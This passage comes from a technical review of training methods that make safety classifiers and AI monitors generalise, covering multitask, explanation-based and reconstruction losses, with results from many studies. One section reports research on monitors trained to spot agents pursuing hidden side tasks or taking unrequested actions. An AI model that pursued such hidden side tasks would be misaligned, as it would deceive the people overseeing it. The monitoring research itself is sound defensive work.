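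They found two remedies. The first is to train the model on all the verdicts and then on the instructions, so no batch contains both. This staged training worked about as well as classification training alone at all three model sizes, although the gains lasted much better in the largest model than in the smallest. The second is to keep the data mixed but multiply the classification loss by 125, which they tested on the smallest model. In the mixture above, that factor would still give the verdicts only about 0.05% of the weight.

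Such a small weight may be enough because Martin and Roger discarded the original instruction responses and had the Qwen3 model they were about to train write new ones. When a model trains on text sampled from itself, the expected gradient is zero, so this data changes the model very little at first. Once classification training has altered the model, the same data pulls it back towards its original behaviour. This probably helps explain why instruction training reduced overflowing and sticking. Responses from a different model would also teach new habits, and the classification gains might then fade faster.

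Staged training, like pretraining, is not strictly an auxiliary objective. The shuffled experiment is only weak evidence against Caruana's preference for training tasks together, because the experiment's main problem was the weighting, which a multiplier can correct.

### Effects on reasoning and summaries

Some monitors reason in writing before they give a score. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3-8B only on one-token cyber-harm verdicts, then let it reason before scoring. Its AUROC rose from 0.84 before training to 0.94 after. When they sampled reasoning eight times for each transcript, the untrained model noticed an agent's side task only sporadically, while a model with classification training noticed it nearly every time. The trained model also gave higher scores when it had noticed a side task. Its scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

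One-token training did about as well as reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts after reasoning, and one-token training followed by reinforcement learning did best. The reinforcement learning was not highly tuned, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better in general. On GPT-OSS-20B, a model that always reasons, the gains in reasoning mode were small and inconsistent.

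The researchers also asked the models to summarise agent transcripts. Training on agent transcripts made the summaries mention dangerous actions more often. Training on cyber harm did not, but it made the summaries more likely to describe those actions as suspicious. The cyber task seems to have changed how the models judged dangerous actions more than their ability to find them.

### Extra tasks and rare counterexamples

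An extra task may help most when the main dataset already contains a few examples that contradict the shortcut. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied this with classifiers that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The main training set has 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora. In this set, pairs that use exactly the same words nearly always have the same meaning, so word matching is a good shortcut. It fails on the test set, PAWS. In one PAWS pair, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, and the second is whether all are dumb or some are smart.

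The auxiliary task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It used two ordinary datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and a third that other researchers had built so that word matching would fail. The model had one BERT encoder for all three datasets and a separate head for each. In the table, a counterexample is a pair for which word matching gives the wrong answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on PAWS |
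|---|---|
| Quora pairs only | 36.1% |
| Quora pairs and auxiliary datasets | 45.9% |
| Both, without 228 random Quora pairs | 44.3% |
| Both, without 228 Quora counterexamples | 38.2% |
| Both, without 727 random MNLI pairs | 45.0% |
| Both, without 727 MNLI counterexamples | 44.3% |

The 228 Quora counterexamples are 0.06% of the main training set, but removing them lowered performance by 7.7 points. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI made little difference. The auxiliary data therefore seems to have helped mainly by making the encoder better at learning from the few counterexamples in the main dataset. Tu and colleagues conclude that multitask training doesn't let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from that dataset.

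The 2.1-point gain that remains without the counterexamples may understate the benefit of the auxiliary data, because the model that scored 36.1% had trained on all 228 of them. A fair comparison would remove them from both models' training data. But even 45.9% is worse than guessing. The gain also varied by task. When the main task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, auxiliary data raised BERT's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% on the test designed to defeat word matching, but it didn't help RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining.

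If safety classifiers behave the same way, a few hundred harmful requests that lack the usual alarming words could determine whether an auxiliary task is worth adding. Jayabahu's conversations with allies contained no counterexamples, so extra tasks would have had none to build on.

### Hate-speech datasets with different definitions

Hate-speech research is a good place to test training on many tasks, because researchers have published dozens of datasets that define hate speech differently. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on one dataset consistently do poorly on others because they rely on features of the source, such as particular slurs. One response is multitask training, which, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), lets a single model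 learn from several yes-or-no datasets, each about a different type of hate.

Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, collected nine datasets and trained BERT on eight at a time, with a head for each. They classified the ninth either by a majority vote of the heads or by freezing the encoder and training a new head on the other eight, with their labels reduced to harmful and harmless. One of the two versions beat every model trained on a single dataset in seven of the nine cases. On a set of tweets about immigrants and women, F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.645, compared with 0.586 for the best single-dataset model.

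On another set of tweets, the same score was about 0.40 at best, compared with 0.60 for the best single-dataset model. Yuan and Rizoiu attribute the gap to that set's unusual labels. Nine users wrote all of its tweets labeled racist.

The multitask encoder was trained on more text than any single-dataset model, so these results don't show how much the separate heads contributed. Training on many datasets also didn't remove every shortcut. When Yuan and Rizoiu applied their method to politicians' tweets, the classifier flagged many by Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. The flagged tweets contained "muslim" or "muslims" 438 times, and the researchers suspect that the model misclassified writing about Islam as hostility towards it. If several datasets share a shortcut, training on all of them may strengthen it.

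Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, put the classification question in the prompt. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 36 English datasets with 61 subtasks and about 650,000 examples. It outperformed models each trained on a single dataset on 14 of 17 test tasks, and the average score rose from 68.0 to 70.3. When they left each test dataset out of training in turn, the average was 56.4, compared with 50.4 for the model before fine-tuning, so the other datasets supplied about 30% of the gain from full training. On six of the 17 tasks, the model scored lower after training on the other datasets than it had before fine-tuning.

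### What makes tasks close enough

Tasks with the same name may not help each other. Three of the six tasks that got worse in Edman and colleagues' experiment concern whether a text is aimed at a particular target. The training data still contained this question from other datasets, but with a different balance of answers. In one dataset, 51% of the examples were targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two. Edman and colleagues suggest differences in annotation guidelines or data collection may be the cause. The model may also have learned how often to answer yes.

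STAND-Guard's results on threats fit this explanation. On the Jigsaw comment dataset, where only 0.3% of comments are threats, F1 rose from 0.006 to 0.300. On Civil Comments, where half the test comments are threats, F1 fell from 0.454 to 0.163, which implies that the model caught only about a tenth of them. In 18 of the 20 training tasks, fewer than a fifth of the examples were harmful. The model had probably learned to flag rarely, which helps when harm is rare but means missing many cases when it is common. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) similarly identifies class imbalance as the decisive factor in transfer between English, French and Arabic.

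If the ranking is good, an operator can correct this kind of error by moving the threshold, so some transfer failures measured by F1 may be less serious than they look. Martin and Roger's AUROC results, by contrast, don't show whether a monitor's usual threshold would still work on a new task.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict transfer by comparing the categories of harm each task covers, but this measure was too coarse. By this measure, 21 of the unseen tasks were equally similar to the training data, yet their changes in F1 ranged from a 72% fall to a nearly eightfold rise.

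Their ablation is more informative. They trained one version of STAND-Guard on public data alone and tested it on four tasks from a private business dataset. The last column shows how much of the gain from full training came from the public data.

| Private task | Original model | Public data only | Public and private data | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.486 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 99% |
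| Self-harm | 0.556 | 0.813 | 0.856 | 86% |
| Sexual content | 0.010 | 0.639 | 0.802 | 79% |
| Hate | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.827 | 31% |

Hate transferred least, perhaps because organisations' definitions of hate vary more than their definitions of violence. Another version trained on private data for the other tasks but on no hate or offensive-language data from any source. It scored 0.729 on private hate, slightly above the 0.700 of the version that had public hate data but no private texts. Private texts labelled for other tasks were therefore at least as useful here as public texts labelled for hate, though the difference is small and comes from a single test set of 1,000 texts.

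Other studies suggest that a dataset's source matters. In Yuan and Rizoiu's study, the two datasets that transferred best to each other came from the same research team, one drawn from Reddit and the other from the social network Gab. Surface similarity also mattered for Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors.

But transfer between similar sources is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the core feature. The Reddit and Gab datasets share a list of hateful keywords used to find candidate posts, so a classifier that relied on those keywords could do well on both. Sticking is also most likely between similar sources. A stricter test uses a task that depends on the intended feature but has a different source, question and typical wording. Cyber harm and ControlArena come fairly close, but both involve computing. To remove that overlap, a developer could train on cyber harm and test on agents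 whose unrequested actions have nothing to do with security, such as spending a user's money or deleting family photographs.

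## Training a classifier to explain its verdict

Someone who labels the printer request as harmful could also record the reason, for example that the person wants notes that will pass as real money. Developers have used such reasons in three training designs:

- In word marking, the classifier learns which words justify the label, such as "passable" and "twenty pound notes".
- In label-first training, it learns to write the verdict and then an explanation.
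- In explanation-first training, it learns to write the explanation and then the verdict.

Word marking and label-first training are strictly auxiliary objectives, because an operator can ignore the marked words, or stop generation after the verdict, without changing the verdict. An explanation-first classifier has to write its explanation before each verdict, so any improvement may come from the extra computation rather than a better encoder.

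The argument for training on explanations is that they give the reason the classifier is meant to learn. When the harm label fits both the person's aim and the word "counterfeit", an explanation can separate the two, as can a label for what the person plans to do with the notes. Annotators can write an explanation without knowing which shortcuts the data contains, as long as they know why the request is harmful.

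What an explanation can change depends on its position. Let x be the request, y the verdict and e the explanation. The two written designs split the same total loss differently:

Label-first: L = −ln p(y | x) − ln p(e | x, y)

Explanation-first: L = −ln p(e | x) − ln p(y | x, e)

In label-first training, the second term is the auxiliary loss. The model already has the correct verdict when it predicts the explanation, so this term trains the encoder only on details that the verdict leaves out. In explanation-first training, the reference explanation usually reveals the verdict. The verdict is then easy to predict, and most of the learning comes from the explanation term. A shortcut can still affect the outcome by determining whether the explanation begins by describing a harm or denying one.

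Word marking gives the encoder less information than a written reason does. Marking "notes" can make the network give that word more weight, but the word also appears in the harmless request about stage money, and the mark doesn't record why the word matters.

### Explanations after the label

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested label-first training on two sizes each of the language models T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 1,000 to 100,000 training examples. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with 1,000 to 7,598 examples. Each example appeared in training twice, once with a human-written explanation and once without, because training only on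 the explained version had worked less well.

The researchers then tested the models on examples where shortcuts fail. For sentence pairs, they used the challenge sets HANS, which targets superficial cues in sentence structure, and CAD, in which people edited sentences to change the correct answer. They also extracted hard examples from the ordinary test sets. For instance, "sleeping" tends to appear in contradictions in the training data, so a pair that contains the word but isn't a contradiction may count as hard.

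The table shows accuracy on sentence pairs after training on 1,000 examples, for the four models that were also trained on shuffled explanations. Changes are in percentage points, relative to training without explanations.

| Model | CAD, no explanations | Own explanations | Shuffled | Hard examples, no explanations | Own explanations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 57.85 | +1.04 | −5.60 | 56.86 | +1.41 | −4.40 |
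| GPT-2-medium | 48.84 | +0.80 | −2.45 | 47.59 | +3.61 | 0.00 |
| BART-large | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| T5-large | 71.08 | +0.62 | −0.23 | 75.45 | −0.42 | −2.62 |

The gains are small, and several are close to their standard errors. The clearest is BART-large's 1.75-point gain on CAD. Shuffled explanations mostly lowered accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come simply from giving the model more text to write. HANS is an exception. T5-large lost 1.13 points there with its own explanations and gained 3.02 with shuffled ones, but all four models were close to chance on HANS at this training size.

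With more data, explanations tended to hurt. On the hard sentence pairs, every model except BART-large eventually did worse on at least some measures. The results for everyday knowledge were less consistent, and most of the gains were about the size of their standard errors. Explanations may hurt with more data because a large dataset already contains many examples that contradict the shortcuts, while a small model has to use some of its capacity to write explanations. Ross and colleagues did not test this directly, but they found that the larger model in a family usually benefited more.

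The effect also depended on the kind of explanation. On the everyday-knowledge questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and combining the two lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer explanations to the same maximum length did not remove the harm. However, GPT-2-medium improved slightly with all three kinds, so these results only weakly support a general rule about what annotators should write.

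These models are tiny by current standards. PerceptGuard is closer to current practice because it applies its rationale loss to a 3-billion-parameter model whose safety head does not read the rationale. The loss raised both recall and false alarms.

### Explanations before the label

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested much larger models, but put the explanation before the label. They fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples per task. They selected the examples so that an irrelevant cue, such as a plural noun, appeared in every example with one label and none with the other. The test sets did not have this correlation.

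Explanations raised the largest model's average accuracy across four cues from 71.4% to 84.4% on sentence pairs and from 69.1% to 79.1% on checking factual claims. They did not raise it on choosing the more plausible of two sentences, where the model had barely used the cues in the first place.

The remaining task, detecting offensive social media posts, is the closest to a safety classifier. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in percent.

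| Cue in every offensive training post | Label only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| No added cue | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| Longer than the median post | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| First verb in the present tense | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Membership of a cluster of similar texts | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| First noun is plural | 74.0 | 80.6 |
| Contains "@" | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Each score comes from 500 posts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the gain for plural nouns is clear. With the "@" cue, writing an explanation first did not stop the model from following the shortcut, and the correlation between the cue and the model's verdicts fell only from 0.991 to 0.915. Ludan and colleagues suggest that a single symbol is an unusually easy cue to learn.

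Another experiment may explain why these results look better than those for label-first training. The researchers varied how strongly one cue correlated with the label on sentence pairs, and repeated the test with 4,000 examples. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations raised or lowered accuracy, compared with training on labels only.

| Correlation of cue and label | Effect with 1,000 examples | Effect with 4,000 examples |
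|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | +5.8 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | +18.4 | +28.8 |

Explanations lowered accuracy when the cue was weak and raised it when its correlation with the labels was about 0.8 or higher. When the cue matched every label, more data lowered the accuracy of label-only training from 61.4% to 58.8% and increased the benefit of explanations. Ross and colleagues saw the opposite effect of data, but their training sets included cases that contradict the shortcuts. The number of such cases may therefore matter more than the size of the dataset. The comparison is inconclusive because the studies also differ in model size and in the position of the explanation.

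The studies agree more closely about model size. Averaged over tasks and cues, explanations raised accuracy by 6.9 points in the largest GPT-3 model and 1.8 in the smallest. Without an added cue, they lowered accuracy by 1.75 points in the largest model and 13.2 in the smallest. T5-base and BART-base, which have about 200 million parameters or fewer, usually lost accuracy even with an added cue. Developers of very small classifiers therefore have little reason to expect this design to help.

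Few safety datasets include written explanations, but a language model may be able to supply them. Explanations GPT-3 wrote when given the correct labels produced gains of 8.3 points on factual claims and 10.1 on sentence pairs, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. Explanations taken from other examples with the same label kept only about 28% of the gain, so most of the gain depended on the explanation fitting the example.

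### Marked words in hate speech

The main dataset for word marking is HateXplain (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020). It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. They marked about 5.5 words per post on average.

Mathew and colleagues used the marks to train BERT's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes to the summary from which the model predicts the label. The auxiliary loss is

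L_aux = −Σ tᵢ ln aᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention on word i and tᵢ is its target, which is higher for marked words. If three words have targets of one third each, the loss is 2.30 when each gets an attention of 0.1, and falls to its minimum of 1.10 when each gets one third. In normal posts, the target is the same for every word. The best auxiliary weight was λ = 100.

With this loss, F1 averaged over the three classes rose from 0.674 to 0.687. The more interesting gain was on posts that mention a community such as Muslims or women, where a classifier can use the community's name as a shortcut for detecting hate. AUROC for separating toxic from normal posts about the same community, combined across communities, rose from 0.762 to 0.807. But all the test posts came from the same dataset, so this is evidence about one known shortcut, not about unfamiliar sources.

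Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did not find the same benefit with a different attention loss. When they varied its weight from 0 to 100 on HateXplain, F1 stayed roughly the same and the community measure stayed between 0.711 and 0.722. Their F1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.010 across training runs, which makes the earlier gain of 0.013 look less certain.

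The evidence from other datasets is more favourable but less specific to safety. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that, on three datasets with strong shortcuts, models given reasons during training did better on clean test sets than models trained without them. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) used synthetic explanations to train a small model to classify prompts and mark the words that explain its decision. It matched or beat larger guardrails on three datasets, in-domain and out-of-domain. That comparison supports the system as a whole but doesn't show how much the word-marking loss contributed.

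### Guard models that reason first

Many recent safety classifiers write their reasoning before the verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built one of the first, *GuardReasoner*, from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They combined four safety datasets and gave GPT-4o each example along with its correct labels. GPT-4o then wrote about 460,000 reasoning steps for 127,000 examples. The researchers trained each model on this text, then had it generate several answers to the same example. Where some answers were right and others wrong, they trained the model further to prefer the right ones.

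The ablation for the 8-billion-parameter model compares training on labels with training on reasoning, before the preference stage. The scores are F1 in percent.

| Task | Labels, WildGuard data only | Labels, all four datasets | Reasoning, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 74.29 | 66.13 | 80.35 |
| Response harm | 74.74 | 79.75 | 80.03 |
| Refusal | 87.65 | 56.57 | 89.64 |
| Average | 78.89 | 67.48 | 83.34 |

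The last two columns use nearly the same examples, and their averages differ by almost 16 points. But the label-only model in this comparison is suspiciously weak. Adding three datasets lowered its refusal score by 31 points, so something other than a lack of reasoning probably went wrong. Compared with the better of the two label-only models on each task, reasoning added 6.1 points for prompts, 0.3 for responses and 2.0 for refusals. On the same basis, the smaller models gained on prompts and responses but lost about 2 points on refusals.

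Some of the benchmarks come from the same sources as the training data. The table compares the final 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner with WildGuard, which outputs only labels.

| Prompt benchmark | Same source as GuardReasoner's training data | GuardReasoner F1 | WildGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Yes | 78.79 | 70.80 |
| Aegis | Yes | 90.18 | 89.40 |
| WildGuardTest | Yes | 89.17 | 88.90 |
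| OpenAI Moderation | No | 72.00 | 72.10 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | No | 99.50 | 99.50 |
| HarmBench | No | 91.86 | 98.90 |

GuardReasoner has no advantage on the benchmarks from other sources. Its large lead on ToxicChat may come from training on ToxicChat data, which WildGuard did not have. The two classifiers use different base models, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of reasoning, but it doesn't support the claim that reasoning improves generalization to new sources. Llama Guard 3, another label-only classifier, scored 79.69 on OpenAI Moderation.

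Even an improvement in a controlled comparison would not show that training on explanations had changed the encoder, because the gain could come from reasoning at inference. GuardReasoner generates about 260 tokens per query and takes 36 milliseconds, compared with 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds for the label-only version. Testing the encoder would require the same model to give its verdict without reasoning. A model can also reason at inference without having been trained on explanations. Martin and Roger trained their monitor only on one-token verdicts, and this training also made its reasoning more useful.

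Later systems have changed the form of the reasoning and how developers train it. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes GuardReasoner-VL and a multilingual classifier called X-Guard as extensions of the approach. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a safeguard that reasons about the user's intent.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that writes a safe and an unsafe interpretation of a prompt before choosing between them. For the printer request, the safe interpretation might involve a film prop, and the classifier would then have to find something in the request that rules it out. ARBITER learns from reasoning the model generated itself rather than from a larger teacher model. Its training loss weights the parts of the output separately, which can keep long reasoning from outweighing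 a short verdict. The paper reports better results than strong guardrails on both familiar and out-of-domain tests.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaces the written reasoning with 32 internal slots: eight for the safe interpretation, eight for the unsafe one and 16 for weighing them. The classifier then writes its verdict, followed by the exact words that make the prompt unsafe. This order makes those words a label-first auxiliary target.

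### Plausible explanations and the basis of the verdict

A model can learn to write good explanations without using the same features for its verdict. In a model trained to give its label first, the explanation comes too late to affect the verdict on that request, and a large encoder can keep separate features for the verdict and the explanation.

Word marking provides the clearest evidence that this happens. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised the weight of their attention loss from 0 to 100, the model's match with the annotators' marks rose from 0.019 to 0.572, but its verdicts barely changed. The match score counts a post when the two sets of words overlap by more than half. The loss applied to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the other 143 could still pass on whatever the verdict relied on. In the original HateXplain experiment, the verdicts improved slightly while the match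 fell from 0.130 to 0.120. A better match with human reasons therefore doesn't reliably show that the classifier has improved.

Another test is to delete the words that a model marks as important and measure how far its confidence in the verdict falls. Confidence fell by 0.447 for ordinary BERT and by 0.417 for the version of their model that Eilertsen and colleagues recommend, so the words their model marked were no more influential, although they looked more like the words a human would mark. But when only the marked words remained, their model's confidence fell less than ordinary BERT's. The marked words were enough to support the verdict, but the model could often reach it without them.

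Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained the same kind of model on randomly sampled words instead of the annotators' majority choice. F1 fell from 0.682 to 0.659 in English but only from 0.906 to 0.904 in Portuguese, so the choice of words hardly mattered on the Portuguese data. The English result is harder to interpret because the model trained on random words matched the reference marks about as well as the model trained on the majority choice (0.557 and 0.539, respectively). This suggests that the random words were related to the human ones.

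When a classifier writes its explanation before its verdict, the explanation can influence the verdict, but it may still be a rationalization. In Ludan and colleagues' "@" experiment, the model's verdicts followed the symbol almost perfectly, even though the explanations it was trained on were about the content of the posts. The ARBITER paper also warns that written reasoning can be plausible without reflecting the real basis of a decision, and it tests whether the phrases ARBITER cites are faithful.

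People can find such explanations persuasive. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel cases that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, using its predictions and explanations. With the new labels, its F1 on OpenAI Moderation rose from 72.00 to 83.36, while Llama Guard 3's fell from 79.69 to 77.66. Some of the original labels were probably wrong. But the annotators saw GuardReasoner's explanations and reviewed only its apparent errors, so the new scores are biased in its favour.

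An auxiliary explanation objective can be useful even when the explanations are unfaithful, as long as it improves the verdict on cases where the shortcut fails. Ludan and colleagues say explicitly that they use explanations as a training signal and do not claim that they reveal how the model decides. A developer can test whether the content of the explanations helps by training one classifier on matching explanations and another on explanations shuffled among examples with the same label. If both do equally well on cases where the shortcut fails, the content has not helped the verdict, even if the explanations are convincing.

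## Adding text prediction and reconstruction losses

Explanations have to come from a person or another model, but text prediction needs no annotation because the text supplies its own answers. In masked-word prediction, the computer hides some of the words in a request and the model guesses them from the rest. In next-word prediction, the model guesses each word from the words before it. Reconstruction is the general case: the model restores an input that the computer has damaged, for instance by adding noise. Language models learn one of these tasks in pretraining, and keeping it as an auxiliary objective gives

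L = L_main + λ · L_text

The usual argument for adding these losses is that a language model needs very little of what it knows to judge harm. To predict the hidden words "twenty pound" in the printer request, the model has to represent what kind of notes a person might print at home. Training on the verdict alone does not push the encoder to keep such features if it can classify the training data without them, although they may matter for unfamiliar requests. A stronger claim is that reconstruction favours the core feature over a shortcut.

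### How fine-tuning distorts features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared training a whole pretrained network with training only a linear head on frozen features. Training the whole network works well on data similar to the training set, but it can do worse than training only the head on very different, out-of-distribution (OOD) data. According to the paper's theory, fine-tuning changes the features of training examples more than those of OOD examples. Because the head adapts to the changed features, it is less accurate on OOD examples.

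For example, suppose a pretrained encoder represents a harmful aim with a strength of 1 in both direct questions and role-play scripts. The classifier computes its score by multiplying this strength by a head weight v, and the correct score is 1. The developer trains only on direct questions. Training can change both v and the strength in direct questions, b, but the strength in role-play scripts stays at 1.

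| Training method | b | v | Score, direct question | Score, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything at once, starting from v = 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Head first, then everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a squared-error loss and small steps, v² − b² stays constant during training. It starts at −1, and training stops when v × b = 1, which gives the values in the middle row. Part of the increase in v × b comes from the encoder instead of the head, but only for the format in the training data.

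The 2022 study recommends the remedy in the bottom row, which improved accuracy on both familiar and OOD data. A text-prediction loss would work differently. The original text head is tuned to a strength of b = 1, so a rise to 1.27 makes its word predictions worse, and the auxiliary loss pushes b back down. The classification head then has to supply the missing weight. The loss protects only features that help predict text, whether they are shortcuts or core features.

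### Reward models that keep predicting text

The clearest test of this idea comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people would like them. They resemble safety classifiers in design, with a small scoring head on a language model, but they learn from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original text head and trained both heads on the same hidden states. Their loss is

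L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

In the version they recommend, L_text rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred response. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with a frozen encoder, using a 2-billion-parameter base model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model chose the response that people preferred. MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, are both out-of-distribution.

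| Training pairs | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen encoder | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuning and text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuning and text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
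| 400,000 | Frozen encoder | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuning and text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder on familiar data but did worse on HHH-Alignment, as the distortion theory predicts. On MT-Bench, the two performed about equally. With more data, fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder on HHH-Alignment too, so distortion seems to matter most when labels are scarce. The text loss helped at every data size, and it usually helped more on out-of-distribution data than on familiar data.

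Two details complicate the comparison. The regularized model has a larger, nonlinear head, while the fine-tuned baseline has a linear one, so the head may account for part of the gain. The text loss also uses the human labels, since it trains only on preferred responses, so it could teach the encoder what good responses look like as well as preserve old features.

In a control that addresses the second point, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses with ordinary pretraining text from websites, books and scientific papers. With 400,000 pairs, HHH-Alignment accuracy was 79.2%, almost the same as with the preferred responses. With 40,000 pairs, accuracy fell to 74.5%, leaving half of the original gain, although nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench remained. Text that contains no information about preferences can therefore provide much of the benefit, which supports the preservation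 argument.

The best evidence about the head comes from RewardBench, a benchmark on which a linear version of the regularized model was also tested. Of these tests, RewardBench's safety section is the closest to what a safety classifier does.

| Base model | Training pairs | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 40,000 | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 400,000 | 73.8 | 80.3 |
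| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 40,000 | 74.7 | 81.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 400,000 | 86.7 | 86.3 |

The text loss added 5.5 to 6.8 points in three cases and nothing in the fourth, which combined the larger model with the larger dataset. A developer with a strong base model and plenty of labels may gain little. In a separate comparison, however, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with the text loss scored 89.4 on safety, while an existing reward model with the same base and training data scored 87.8.

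The auxiliary weight needs care. The default α is 0.01, which looks negligible, but the text loss is large. Their formula is

L_text = −ln σ(0.1 · ln p)

where p is the probability of the whole preferred response and σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If ln p is −200, which is plausible for a response of a few hundred words, L_text is about 20 and contributes 0.2 to the total. The reward loss of a model that can't tell two responses apart is 0.69.

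For long responses, this formula is almost the same as using −ln p with α = 0.001. With that simpler form and 40,000 pairs, HHH-Alignment accuracy was 80.7%. Raising α to 0.005 reduced it to 72.4%, removing four-fifths of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, though MT-Bench accuracy rose slightly. A value of α copied from another project could easily be wrong by a factor of five, especially if one team sums the loss over words and the other averages it.

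They also tested what happens when someone searches for responses that the reward model scores highly. For each prompt, they generated up to 405 responses and selected the one with the highest reward. A separate model that stood in for human judgement then scored the selections. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the average score rose by 1.5 with the text loss and only 0.5 without it. An attacker who tries hundreds of phrasings against a safety classifier is running a similar search, so the result is encouraging. But these responses came from ordinary sampling, and an attacker can also invent kinds of text that a chatbot would rarely produce.

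### A model in which reconstruction favours the core feature

Preserving features doesn't determine which of them the verdict uses. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) argue that reconstruction can influence this choice too. In their artificial data, each example has a label y and a shortcut attribute s, each either −1 or 1. The two match in 900 of 1,000 training examples. The classifier sees two numbers, a core feature equal to y plus random noise with variance 0.6, and a shortcut feature equal to s plus random noise with variance 0.1. A linear classifier tends to rely on the shortcut feature because it is less noisy.

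The auxiliary task adds further noise ε to each feature x and asks the model to recover the original value. Suppose the model reconstructs each feature separately by multiplying the noisy value by a weight w. The best weight minimises the average of (x − w(x + ε))². Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = E[x²] / (E[x²] + σ²_noise)

where E[x²] is the average squared value of the feature and σ²_noise is the variance of the added noise. Since each feature is centred on 1 or −1, E[x²] is 1 plus the feature's variance. With a noise variance of 1, the ideal weights are

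core: 1.6 / 2.6 = 0.615

shortcut: 1.1 / 2.1 = 0.524

The reconstruction loss gives more weight to the core feature than to the shortcut because the core feature varies more, so ignoring it adds more reconstruction error. That extra variation also makes the core feature a noisier sign of the label, so the classification loss gives more weight to the shortcut.

Ideal reconstruction weights of 0.615 for the core feature and 0.524 for the shortcut do not by themselves change the verdict, because a flexible encoder can still make the verdict rely on the shortcut. For example, the encoder could multiply the core feature by 0.62 and the shortcut by 9.38. The reconstruction head would then recover the ideal weights by multiplying the core feature by almost 1 and the shortcut by 0.056, but the classification head would receive a greatly amplified shortcut.

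Kulkarni and colleagues therefore limit the encoder's capacity by fixing the sum of its two multipliers. If the sum is 0.1, the encoder can't reach the ideal reconstruction weights, and more weight on one feature means less on the other. The first small amount of weight lowers the reconstruction loss in proportion to E[x²], which is 1.6 for the core feature and 1.1 for the shortcut, so putting it on the core feature lowers the loss more. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) with an auxiliary weight of 10.

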